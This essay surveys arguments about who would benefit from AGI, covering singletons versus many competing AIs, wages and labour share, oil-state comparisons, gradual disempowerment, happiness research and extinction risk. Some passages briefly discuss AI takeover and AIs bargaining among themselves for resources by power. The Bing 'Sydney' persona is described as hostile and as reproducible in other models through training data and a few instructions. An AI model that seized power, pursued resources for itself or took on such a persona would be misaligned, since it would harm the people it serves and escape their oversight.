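Some writers therefore look to a singleton, which could be a world government or an AI system. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable in a world of many independent powers, but adds that it could be good, bad or neutral. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a power that would protect human values from competition. He doubts that an ordinary authoritarian state could do this, because foreign rivals without its restrictions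 would outcompete it.

### The case against a singleton

A singleton would replace the danger of competition with the danger of a ruler whom nobody can remove, and it might also be impossible. *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in Palladium, argues that no mind or government can stay unified once it has no outside enemy. Its departments and data centres would have different jobs and need different resources, so they would compete for power and occasionally fight. Its values would also become outdated as it changed the world. For example, Americans in the eighteenth century had a fairly clear idea of liberty, but the essay claims that the idea's success has since made it ambiguous and even harmful.

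The essay supports this with mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which suggest that no consistent system of calculation can fully predict its own consequences. Like Rice's theorem, these results rule out a perfect guarantee, but a government can work without one. A government also doesn't need to agree about everything to enforce one rule. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nearly everything in the 1970s, but both helped eradicate smallpox.

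A rule on copying would be harder to maintain, because someone could always profit by breaking it. If digital workers doubled every month, a singleton distracted by an internal quarrel for ten months could find a thousand times as many. Palladium's argument is therefore more convincing against a limit that must hold for millions of years than against one that need only hold for a few centuries. The essay welcomes endless struggle, since struggle also produced human beings and everything they value. This should not reassure anyone who wants people to keep the gains from AGI, because the same process could replace humans.

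In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared a world under one AI, which he calls "AI monotheism", with a world of many AIs of similar power. Under a single AI, the outcome depends on whether its makers got its values right the first time. With many, people could learn from early failures. Well-behaved systems could also contain bad ones, much as the police contain criminals, unless attacking is far easier than defending. But competition might push even well-behaved systems to spend less on people and more on expansion.

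Millidge leans weakly towards expecting many AIs. Training a new model now takes three to six months, so a company six months ahead of its rivals would have time for only one or two rounds of improvement before they caught up. If one system still pulled ahead, the others could join forces against it. He also notes that defences against a hostile AI taking over would equally stop a friendly one from suppressing dangerous rivals.

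He suggests that a group of AIs, none of which could defeat the rest, might agree to divide resources according to their power. The agreement could also limit copying and spare them an endless arms race. People would benefit only if some of the AIs making the agreement were acting for them and had enough power to insist on a share.

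## Whether people would keep a share of the gains

Until now, most people have been able to insist on a share because somebody needed their work. An employer who pays too little loses staff, and a government whose people stop working loses tax revenue. AGI could weaken this bargaining power, so the gains might be large and still go mainly to whoever owns the machines.

### Pay when a machine can do the same job

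Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year, and a system that could do all her work would cost $200,000 a year to run, so her job is safe for now. If the cost halves every year, it reaches $50,000 after two years and $12,500 after four. Her employer then has no reason to pay her more than $12,500, and she has to accept that or find work that is still expensive to automate.

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), gives a reason why the bookkeeper's pay might not fall towards zero even if the cost kept halving. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Compute would still have a price, because the chips that replace her could be used to design drugs instead. Her pay would therefore settle at the value of the compute needed to do her work.

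Machines might also leave some jobs to people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. An economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, but not unless its bottleneck work also grows or becomes ever more valuable. He expects machines to take on all the bottleneck work eventually. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile, so a hotel receptionist could keep her job for life without sharing in the growth.

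In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

output = A × (machine compute + human work measured in compute)

where A is what one unit of compute adds to output. If the population stays the same, the human part stays fixed while the machine part grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo estimates that all today's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, eight billion brains can perform 8 × 10²⁵, so compute would have to double 16 or 17 times before machines matched them and labour's share fell to half. At the higher figure, it would have to double 23 times. But software may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, in which case machines would overtake people sooner and human work would be worth less compute.

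### Why total wages might still rise

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If a cross-section of workers moved to a valley and worked as people did before, without AGI, they would produce as much as they used to. The move would raise total output if they had been earning less than that outside the valley. But a competitive economy already uses workers where they add most, so no such move can raise output, and total wages outside must be at least as high as before.

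This argument covers only total pay. Bookkeepers could lose half their pay while plumbers gained more than the bookkeepers lost. The valley also needs land. Suppose a tenant farmer there grows crops worth $60,000 a year and pays $15,000 in rent. If a company offers the landlord $50,000 to put solar panels for a data centre on the field, the farmer has to match the offer and keeps $10,000 instead of $45,000. A farmer who owned the field could rent it to the company and live better than before. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if resources are scarce, although he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and the returns to land would still rise when taken together, but that combined total can rise while the tenant's income falls.

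Whether workers gain also depends on the starting point. Restrepo compares the world after AGI with one that has no compute, but today's workers already use computers. In *Discussion*, a published comment, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. An accountant who moved to the valley without her spreadsheet would earn less than she does now.

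They also question whether employers would keep paying workers what their work adds to output, as Restrepo assumes. The owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to pay less. The change could be slow, though. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, such as inspecting products, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

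In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. They rank tasks by complexity and suppose that machines take over ever more complex ones. Automation crowds people into the tasks that remain, while new capital makes their work there more valuable. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation gets too far ahead of investment.

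Korinek and Suh define AGI as the ability to do every task that people can do. By that definition, their most hopeful scenario for wages is one in which machines never quite reach AGI.

The wage collapse they describe is more compatible with Restrepo's result than it seems. People who can do the last essential tasks may earn a great deal shortly before full automation. Restrepo also expects their pay to drop when a machine learns those tasks. Wages could therefore fall a long way from a high peak and still end up above their level before AGI. Workers would then be better off than earlier generations, but the fall would hurt anyone who took out a mortgage at the peak.

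### A small share of a large total

A falling share of income doesn't have to mean a falling income. Labour now receives about 60 percent of American GDP. Suppose its share drops to 1 percent while output grows a hundredfold. If today's output is 100, workers' total income goes from 60 to 100, a rise of two thirds. In general,

new labour income / old labour income = growth in output × new share / old share

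The table gives workers' total income as a multiple of today's, starting from a share of 60 percent.

| Labour's share falls to | Output grows 10 times | Output grows 100 times | Output grows 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 17 | 170 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.17 | 1.7 |

Timing matters as much as the final figures. If labour's share fell to 10 percent when output had only tripled, workers would earn half their present income. Later growth might make up for the loss, but few families could wait ten years for it.

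In the hundredfold example, capital owners' income rises almost 250-fold, from 40 to 9,900. Workers could buy more manufactured goods, but capital owners would outbid them for nearly every flat in central Paris.

Many workers own some capital through pensions or houses, but according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of the world's people owned only about 2 percent of its wealth. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI could make inequality much worse. At present, a country that keeps adding machines runs short of people to work with them, so each new machine earns less and wages rise. If robots could do the people's work too, this would no longer limit inequality, and the fortunes of those who save most would keep growing faster than everyone else's. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 10 percent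 a year while the other grows by 5 percent, the first will be about ten times as large after fifty years.

### Jobs in 2026

So far there is little sign of a general collapse in work. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their Stanford "Canaries" study of employment in the United States and found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

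Remote work could explain part of the gap. People can do many of the most exposed jobs from home, and a firm whose staff rarely meet may avoid hiring beginners, who are the hardest to train remotely. Even if AI is responsible, a shortage of first jobs in some occupations is weak evidence about a world where machines can do every job. It does show that the harm can fall on one group long before it appears in overall figures.

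### Governments that live on oil

If most people no longer received much of the economy's output through wages, they would need another claim on it, through property or the state. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful people would lose their reason to honour such claims. They compare AGI to oil. A government that relies on taxes from workers needs them to be healthy, educated and reasonably willing to pay, but one that relies on oil can neglect them as long as production continues.

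Equatorial Guinea is a good example. Companies found large oil fields off its coast in the 1990s, and within about fifteen years its average income had reached the level of some European countries. Most of its people stayed poor, while the family of Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled since 1979, became very rich. Obiang was already a dictator before the oil was found, but the oil let him grow rich without making his people productive.

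Norway is an exception to this pattern. When companies found oil there in 1969, the country was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service. The state takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits in tax and invests its oil income in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each inhabitant. Governments normally spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year, so later generations should benefit too.

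A government with a rich source of income outside its people's work doesn't necessarily neglect them. Institutions make a great difference, especially if they are strong before the money arrives. But Norway's government still depended on its citizens, most of whom worked outside the oil industry, paid taxes and could have brought the country to a halt by striking. Norway is good evidence that voters with this kind of power can secure a share of a windfall, but weaker evidence that they could keep it after machines had taken over their jobs.

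### Economy, culture and state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond government revenue. They think the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because none of the three can run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in all three, and it could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked.

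In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and most people can spend because they work. If more spending came from AI systems buying power and chips for other AI systems, firms would increasingly produce for AI systems. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would be richer than today but have little say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to pay for land, energy and other necessities, although entertainment may be almost free.

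The paper's wage chart follows only one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, as Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* The economic part of the argument is weaker if people keep finding work that machines can't do.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. A movement that ruined its followers usually died out, because it needed people to carry it on. AI systems could keep such a movement going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later systems. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

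The state depends on people for more than taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Even oil-rich dictators have had to respect this check, but automated weapons and surveillance could remove it. Laws that AI systems wrote for other AI systems to interpret might also become too complicated for people to use without a machine's help.

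Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state could correct a bad economy, or the reverse, because each influences the other. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. Supporters of redistribution also tend to miss that people who live on government payments can't threaten to withhold money from the government, as taxpayers can, and have to worry that the government will withhold money from them.

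The paper gives good reasons to expect weaker incentives to look after people, but states also have incentives that don't depend on production. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Pensioners vote, and younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Part of this support comes from workers, who have power of their own, so it may not survive once hardly anyone works. Still, it is a large exception to the idea that states look after only those who produce.

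### Whether the owners would be left out too

On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry predicts that even the owners would eventually lose, through a process he calls economic decoupling. The machine economy would first stop depending on most people, and only a small elite could still pay for the machines. Then the elite would lose its place in the economy too. Whoever controls the machines would fear that a well-trained heir would take over too early, so he would teach the heir too little to run them. After several generations, nobody in the family would know how to run them.

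The story about heirs is weak, because kings faced the same danger and most still had their children taught to rule. A modern owner could also leave the machines to an AI manager. He would then depend on something he couldn't check, and the real danger would be the loss of control that Landry describes elsewhere.

Decoupling doesn't have to hurt the people it leaves out. They could go on trading with one another, as in Restrepo's valley, if they kept enough land and energy. They would be worse off if the machine economy could outbid them for that land and energy or take it by force.

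Kulveit and colleagues mention Millidge's example of England's landowners, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to factory owners. Holding capital at the start therefore doesn't guarantee influence later. But many of those families stayed very rich. The Grosvenors, for example, still own large parts of Mayfair, one of the most expensive districts in London. People who own valuable property can lose most of their influence and still live comfortably, as long as the courts protect it.

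### Property, funds and taxes

The owners of AI companies would have some reason to want strong courts, because a government that can seize a retired teacher's shares can also seize theirs. But states have often protected one group's property while taking another's. American courts, for example, upheld settlers' deeds to land that the government had forced Native Americans to give up. Property rights also would not help people who own no property.

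Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its income. Even a small public stake could be enough. In the hundredfold example, a fund that owned 1 percent of all capital would receive 99 a year, about as much as the whole economy produces today. A government could buy that stake for much less now than after the growth had begun, unless prices already reflect the growth investors expect.

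People could still lose the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil income was low, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Giving people their own shares would make such cuts harder, but people can sell shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, and many sold them for very little to buyers who became rich. A government could forbid sales, but then people couldn't sell their shares when they badly needed the money.

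Trammell and Patel favour heavy taxes on capital. As with a tax on digital workers, countries would have to coordinate to stop owners from moving their capital abroad. Land can't move, so a single country could tax it more easily, though land may become a small part of total wealth. Kulveit and colleagues also propose progressive taxes on income from AI, but warn that companies will try harder to get round rules that cost them more.

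### Cheap goods

People might gain without any tax or fund if AGI made things cheap enough. Someone whose income halves while all prices fall by 90 percent can buy five times as much as before. This is one of the best replies to the claim that only owners would benefit, since anyone with a little money would pay the lower prices.

Lower prices make up for lost income much less well when people need things that machines can't make more of. Suppose a woman earns $3,000 a month and spends half of it on rent. If her income halves and her rent stays the same, the rent takes all of it, leaving her nothing for coats, however cheap they are. Cheap goods would help her far more if her city also built enough homes, or if she owned the one she lives in.

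### AI on the citizens' side

Unlike oil, AI can help a villager read the national budget or take her landlord to court. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with other AI systems. Drago and Laine want powerful AI to spread widely so that ordinary people can use it to stay economically useful.

The 2023 essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that earlier machines moved workers into more skilled tasks, but AGI would leave no such tasks, and a worker's last advantage might be that her body costs less than a robot. A commenter replies that even if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what the customer wanted, and customers would buy that one. Competition often works this way in ordinary markets, but it helps only customers who still have money, so the reply assumes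 people would still have the income it is supposed to protect.

A rich opponent could also run far more AI than a poor one. That matters most where the two sides compete directly, as in an election campaign. It matters less where the law favors the poorer side. For example, a tenant whose landlord has illegally kept her deposit needs only a competent lawyer and a court that people can't buy, even if the landlord has a better lawyer.

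### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the broader criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the main force in history and people as almost passive. He argues that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts the process. He expects people to form movements, fight over what AI means and force changes of direction. Different countries may also follow very different paths.

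Beliefs about AGI can have large effects before it exists. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. The 2023 essay describes one possible form, in which states bomb data centres because they fear an aligned AGI that would serve someone else's values.

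The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and propose ways to do so. But it is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. It is less reassuring about the result, because a revolt could either win people a share of the gains or bring in a government that uses AI to prevent further revolts.

The timing of a revolt may matter more than its size. A general strike can stop a country that relies on human train drivers and nurses, but it would do much less once machines do those jobs. People who want a legal claim on the gains therefore have good reason to secure it while a strike would still be effective.

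## Whether abundance would make lives better

Even if AGI supplies everything its makers promise and everybody gets a legally secured share of the gains, the money might do little to improve their lives. They might soon take abundance for granted, care mainly about having more than their neighbours, or find nothing left worth doing.

### Adaptation

People get used to an improvement and start to judge their lives by a higher standard, which psychologists call adaptation. A family's first car is exciting, for example, but five years later it seems ordinary.

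The economist Richard Easterlin raised a similar problem for whole countries in 1974. The Easterlin paradox is that at any given time, richer people and countries are happier on average, but over the long run, countries whose economies grow faster don't gain happiness faster. Happiness here means how satisfied people say they are with their lives, usually on a scale up to 10.

*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends this finding with O'Connor and Easterlin's analysis of data from up to 123 countries. Their largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of annual economic growth would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. In Nigeria, output per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet life satisfaction fell. Life satisfaction stagnated in India despite similarly fast growth, and rose only modestly in Brazil while output per person more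 than doubled.

Other economists read the evidence differently. In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) found that people in richer countries were clearly happier, and found no level of wealth beyond which the difference disappeared. They also found that happiness tended to rise as a country's economy grew.

O'Connor replies that many critics mistake short-term movements for long-term ones. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so a few years of data can show a link between growth and happiness that disappears over several decades. That is a good reason to use long periods. But O'Connor and Easterlin also exclude 13 formerly communist countries whose surveys began only after communism collapsed, because rising happiness there may have been a recovery. This is defensible, and even among those 13, happiness did not recover faster where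 the economy grew faster. Still, including them would make the overall link look stronger, so the result depends partly on excluding them.

Growth under AGI could also be far faster than either side has studied, in which case even a weak link between growth and happiness could matter. If O'Connor and Easterlin's largest estimate held at any growth rate, happiness in a country whose economy grew by 10 percent a year would rise a full point more over about 12 years than in one growing by 2 percent. No country has grown that fast for long enough to test this.

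The surveys may also understate how much growth has improved people's lives. A woman who rated her life a 7 in 1960 and does so again today might be using the same number for a much better life. She might, for example, refuse to go back to the dentistry of 1960 at any price. Her rating would still be accurate as a measure of how satisfied she felt, which hadn't changed.

### Lottery winners and cash payments

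Lotteries offer a cleaner test because people win by chance. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Philip Brickman and his colleagues compared 22 big winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and found no significant difference in happiness. Many people have cited this as evidence that money doesn't make people happier.

The study was too small to support that conclusion. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, recalculated its result to compare it with their own. The average prize was worth about $1.18 million in 2011 prices. By their figures, the winners could have been from 0.4 standard deviations less happy than the others to 0.7 happier. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and on most happiness scales it is just under 2 points out of 10.

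Their own study covered 3,362 responses from Swedish lottery players, who had won a total of $277 million. The players responded 5 to 22 years after the draw, and the researchers compared those who had the same chances but won different amounts, including some who won nothing. The invitation to take part did not mention lotteries, and the researchers published their analysis plan before they saw any answers.

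| Outcome | Effect of winning $100,000, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |
| Happiness in Brickman's study | 0.014 | −0.035 to 0.063 |

The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect was 0.058 standard deviations. This is strong evidence against the idea that people always adapt completely. But $100,000 raised life satisfaction by only about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Winners also judged their lives to be better without clearly feeling better day to day. Someone who thinks a good life consists mainly of good feelings will therefore find the study much less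 encouraging than someone who trusts people's own judgments of their lives.

Lindqvist and colleagues also estimated what a percentage change in income would do. By their figures,

change in life satisfaction = 0.38 × ln(new income / old income)

in standard deviations, where ln is the natural logarithm. A tenfold rise in income would add 0.88 standard deviations, or about 1.7 points. The equivalent figure for happiness is 0.17 instead of 0.38, which gives about 0.7 points. These would be large improvements for a whole population, although a tenfold rise is well beyond what most of the winners received.

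A recent American trial is less encouraging. OpenResearch, a non-profit research group that Altman helped to fund, organised it with university economists. Two charities gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

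*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients of the larger payment scored higher on every measure of wellbeing in the first year. In the second year, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. By the end, recipients scored slightly lower than the comparison group, though chance could easily explain the gap. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for stress and psychological distress, and rules out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations, averaged over the three years.

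Adaptation could explain this, but other explanations are also plausible. In the first year, recipients found it much easier than the comparison group to afford food, but by the end they found it no easier. Getting used to having enough food would not make food harder to afford, so the payments themselves may have been making less difference. Recipients and the other adults in their homes worked less, and the household earned about 28 cents less for every dollar received. Recipients' debts also rose about as much as their savings. The first year fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when extra money may have been unusually helpful, and in the third year recipients may have worried about the payments ending.

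The Swedish and American results are easier to reconcile in dollars than in percentages. Over three years, the American recipients got $34,200 more than the comparison group. If each dollar had the same effect as in Sweden, their life satisfaction would rise by about 0.013 standard deviations, which is too little for the trial to have detected. But a dollar should matter more to a poor household. By the formula above, a 40 percent rise in income should add 0.13 standard deviations, which a trial of this size would probably have detected. The fading is therefore evidence against the view that extra income makes poor people lastingly happier by as much as the formula predicts.

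Income from AGI might last for decades, as lottery wealth often does, rather than stop after three years, so the Swedish study is more relevant in this respect. But neither study can show what happens when everyone gets richer, because the recipients' neighbours did not get the money too.

### Rank

If only your income doubles, you become richer relative to me, but if both our incomes double, our relative positions stay the same. Easterlin and O'Connor, in *The Easterlin Paradox*, an earlier paper with the same main title, argue that the paradox arises mainly because people compare their incomes with those of others. If they are right, the lottery results overstate how much abundance for everyone would improve lives.

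In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into those we feel whatever other people have, such as hunger, and those we feel only because we want to be above others. He thought growth could satisfy the first kind within a century, but the second might be insatiable. He also expected a 15-hour working week to be enough by about 2030. Living standards in rich countries have risen roughly as much as he predicted, but most full-time workers still work more than 30 hours a week.

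In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called things "positional goods" if their value depends on how much of them other people have. Suppose a hundred families live around a bay, and one house on the headland has the best view. The richest family buys it by outbidding the second richest, which could afford $2 million. If AGI makes every family ten times richer, builders with robots can give them all better homes, but still only one family can have the best view. The second richest family can now afford $20 million, and the richest still outbids it.

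Hirsch's positional goods also include goods that crowds spoil, such as a quiet beach, and qualifications that help people get jobs mainly by setting them apart from other applicants. Many of the promised benefits of AGI have a positional part and a part that everyone could have.

| Area | What everyone could have | What only some could have |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A cure for malaria | Being the healthiest person in the village |
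| Education | Reading, mathematics, a second language | A place in the top 1 percent of the class |
| Housing | A warm home with enough rooms | The house with the best view |
| Travel | Safer and cheaper flights | A famous beach without other tourists |
| Art | Good music at any time of day | Fame as a musician |

A cured disease is not positional. If doctors cure your malaria, curing your neighbour's as well does not make you less healthy, and it may make you safer because fewer mosquitoes will carry the parasite. Free time also seems less positional than money. In a survey at Harvard's school of public health, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the smaller income. When the choice was about weeks of holiday, far fewer people accepted fewer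 weeks in order to have more than others.

The choices were hypothetical and the group was small and unusual, so half is not a reliable figure for people in general. But if many people care this much about rank, much of the extra income from AGI would go into contests that most of them must lose. They would still have the vaccines and the warm houses. People can also care about different rankings, so one town can have a best baker, a fastest swimmer and a much-loved choirmaster. Positional competition is therefore a good reason to discount forecasts that measure abundance by income, but it doesn't justify expecting no benefit at all.

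### Purpose

Keynes thought people would struggle with leisure because they had learned for so long to strive and not to enjoy. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a much more extreme case, in which technology has solved nearly every practical problem.

He distinguishes two ways in which people could become unnecessary. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the jobs, but people still have good reasons to do things in their free time. A retired bus driver might swim to stay fit, study Italian for a holiday and look after his grandchildren. In "deep redundancy", most of those reasons disappear as well. A pill keeps the driver just as fit as swimming would, a device teaches him Italian overnight, and a machine looks after his grandchildren better than he can. He may still swim if he enjoys it.

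Societies have some idea how to respond to job losses, for example with pensions and clubs. Deep redundancy would also undermine the hobbies and family duties that people turn to when they stop working. Most people have never had to ask whether effort is worthwhile when they could get the same results without it.

Bostrom offers several answers. Pleasure is good without being useful, and technology could provide a great deal of it. People could also have experiences richer than pleasure alone, such as appreciating beauty or understanding difficult ideas. They could do things for their own sake, as children do when they build sandcastles. And they could choose goals that require their own effort. For example, a woman who wants to climb a mountain on foot can't achieve that by taking a helicopter to the summit. Chess is an encouraging example, since millions of people still play it even though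 computers have beaten the best players for decades.

Some purposes would remain without anyone having to invent them. A daughter may want her father to speak at her wedding, and a machine that gives a better speech can't take his place. People also keep promises, honour their dead and continue traditions, and these acts would lose their meaning if machines did them instead.

A surgeon might object that none of this replaces saving a life. She would have lost something valuable, but her patients would have gained much more, and it would be wrong to keep people ill so that surgeons could feel needed. More generally, a goal may seem hollow if you can drop it at any moment without consequences. Friends can partly solve this by relying on one another, as the members of a football team do, but some people would probably still miss feeling that the world needed them. Bostrom's answers make a good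 case that people could live well without useful work, but they don't establish whether most people would.

### Evidence from unemployment and retirement

The most worrying evidence comes from studies of unemployment. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had much more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Many later studies have found that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives, by more than their lost income can explain. Easterlin concluded that higher income does little for happiness over the long run, but that full employment and a good safety net make countries happier. If he was right, AGI could raise incomes with little lasting effect on happiness while removing jobs that contribute a great deal to it.

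Unemployed people live among people who work, and often feel that they should be working too. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement, and found that their life satisfaction rose substantially, although neither their income nor their daily routine changed much. The main change was that they were no longer expected to have a job. If nobody had a job, this part of the harm of unemployment might disappear.

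Retirement is a more hopeful comparison. The economists Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov used the ages at which Americans qualify for pensions to separate the effects of retirement from those of illness, which often leads people to retire. They found that retirement improved life satisfaction. Other research suggests that the effect depends on whether people choose to retire, and that those forced to retire tend to become less satisfied.

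Retirees also differ from people in Bostrom's imagined world because they can look back on decades of useful work, and most have only ten or twenty years to fill. Their grandchildren and local charities still need them. There has not yet been a society whose young people all knew that nobody would ever need their work. The American cash trial comes slightly closer, since its participants were young and worked one or two hours less a week. They spent most of the extra time on leisure but were no happier by the end.

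### Health and longer lives

Better health is probably the strongest reply to all these doubts. Easterlin argued that people compare themselves with others less over health and family than over money, and adapt less to changes in them. People do adapt to illness, and those with serious disabilities are often more satisfied than healthy people would expect. But a kidney stone hurts even when the rest of life is going well, and it hurts just as much if other people have them too. Relief from that pain is welcome even to someone who lacks a sense of purpose.

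Higher incomes alone might not bring these benefits. Miller and colleagues could rule out an improvement in participants' physical health of more than 0.02 standard deviations, although the participants were about 30 years old on average and three years is a short time. O'Connor argues that life expectancy rose because health and sanitation technologies spread, and that this did not depend on GDP. AGI would therefore have to help people mainly by producing treatments and getting them to patients, and money might do little to make up for a lack of treatments.

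A longer life can also be worth having even if no single year is happier than before. Suppose 0 on the satisfaction scale means a life has no value to the person living it, and each year counts in proportion to its score. Then 80 years at 7 add up to 560, and 120 years at 7 add up to 840. Raising all 80 years to 10 would give only 800. The result depends heavily on where the scale puts zero, and some philosophers think a very long life would become tedious. But few healthy 80-year-olds seem to think they have lived too long.

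### Changing people's capacity for satisfaction

If people adapt to every improvement in their lives, they might change the biology that makes them adapt. Some people are naturally much more cheerful than others, and twin studies suggest that genes explain a good part of the difference. In 2019, doctors described a Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, who had felt almost no pain and very little anxiety all her life, which they traced to a rare genetic mutation. An advanced AI might help develop a drug with a similar effect, and Bostrom expects a technologically mature society to have far greater control over its members' moods than such a drug would give.

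Cameron's life also illustrates the objection that pain protects people from injury. She sometimes burned herself on the oven and noticed only when she smelled her skin burning. Dissatisfaction can protect people too, by making them leave a bad job or a cruel husband. Engineers might design a mind that noticed such dangers without suffering, but they would have to understand motivation much better than anyone does now.

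Another objection is that satisfaction should reflect how a person's life is actually going. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to use it, because they want to have friends and write books, not just feel as if they do. The same objection applies to a drug that made someone happy about a friendship that didn't exist, but not to one that helped her enjoy the friends she already had.

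People may also be reluctant to change themselves simply because they are used to how they are. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a test for this. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise people's capacity for happiness should say whether it would be good to lower it. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present level is the best one. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and have children, so there is little reason to think it produced the ideal capacity for happiness.

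The most serious objection is about who would decide. A person who can stop taking a drug keeps some control, but a permanent change would also alter the judgement she would need to decide whether she regretted it. Parents might make the choice for children, who could then never compare the two conditions. A government that no longer needed its people might find it cheaper to make them content than to treat them well. Contented people would be less likely to complain, and their answers to life satisfaction surveys would make the policy look successful.

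## Whether the gains would outlast the dangers that come with them

The total benefit of AGI depends on how long humanity survives to enjoy it as well as on how much better each year becomes. Some critics think AGI would bring humanity's end so much sooner that the lost years would outweigh the improvement. In that case, AGI could cure every disease and humanity would still have less good health in total over its history than it would have had without AGI.

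### Richer years and fewer of them

The hazard rate is the chance in a given year that civilisation ends or is permanently crippled. If the rate stays at *h*, civilisation lasts 1/*h* years on average, much as a boiler with a 1 in 20 chance of failing each year lasts about 20 years. If each year is worth *v*, then

expected total value = *v* / *h*

AGI raises this total only if it multiplies the yearly value by more than it multiplies the hazard.

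Suppose that without AGI, civilisation has a 0.01 percent chance of ending each year, so it lasts 10,000 years on average. Suppose also that AGI makes each year ten times as good but raises the yearly risk to 0.2 percent, which cuts the average to 500 years. Those 500 years are worth as much as 5,000 years without AGI, so AGI halves the total value. If the risk stayed at 0.01 percent, AGI would multiply the total value by ten.

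The table shows how the result depends on the starting hazard. In every row AGI makes each year ten times as good.

| Yearly hazard without AGI | Yearly hazard with AGI | Average years left with AGI | Total value compared with no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,000 | the same |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 500 | half |
| 0.1% | 0.29% | 345 | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 2,000 | 20 times |

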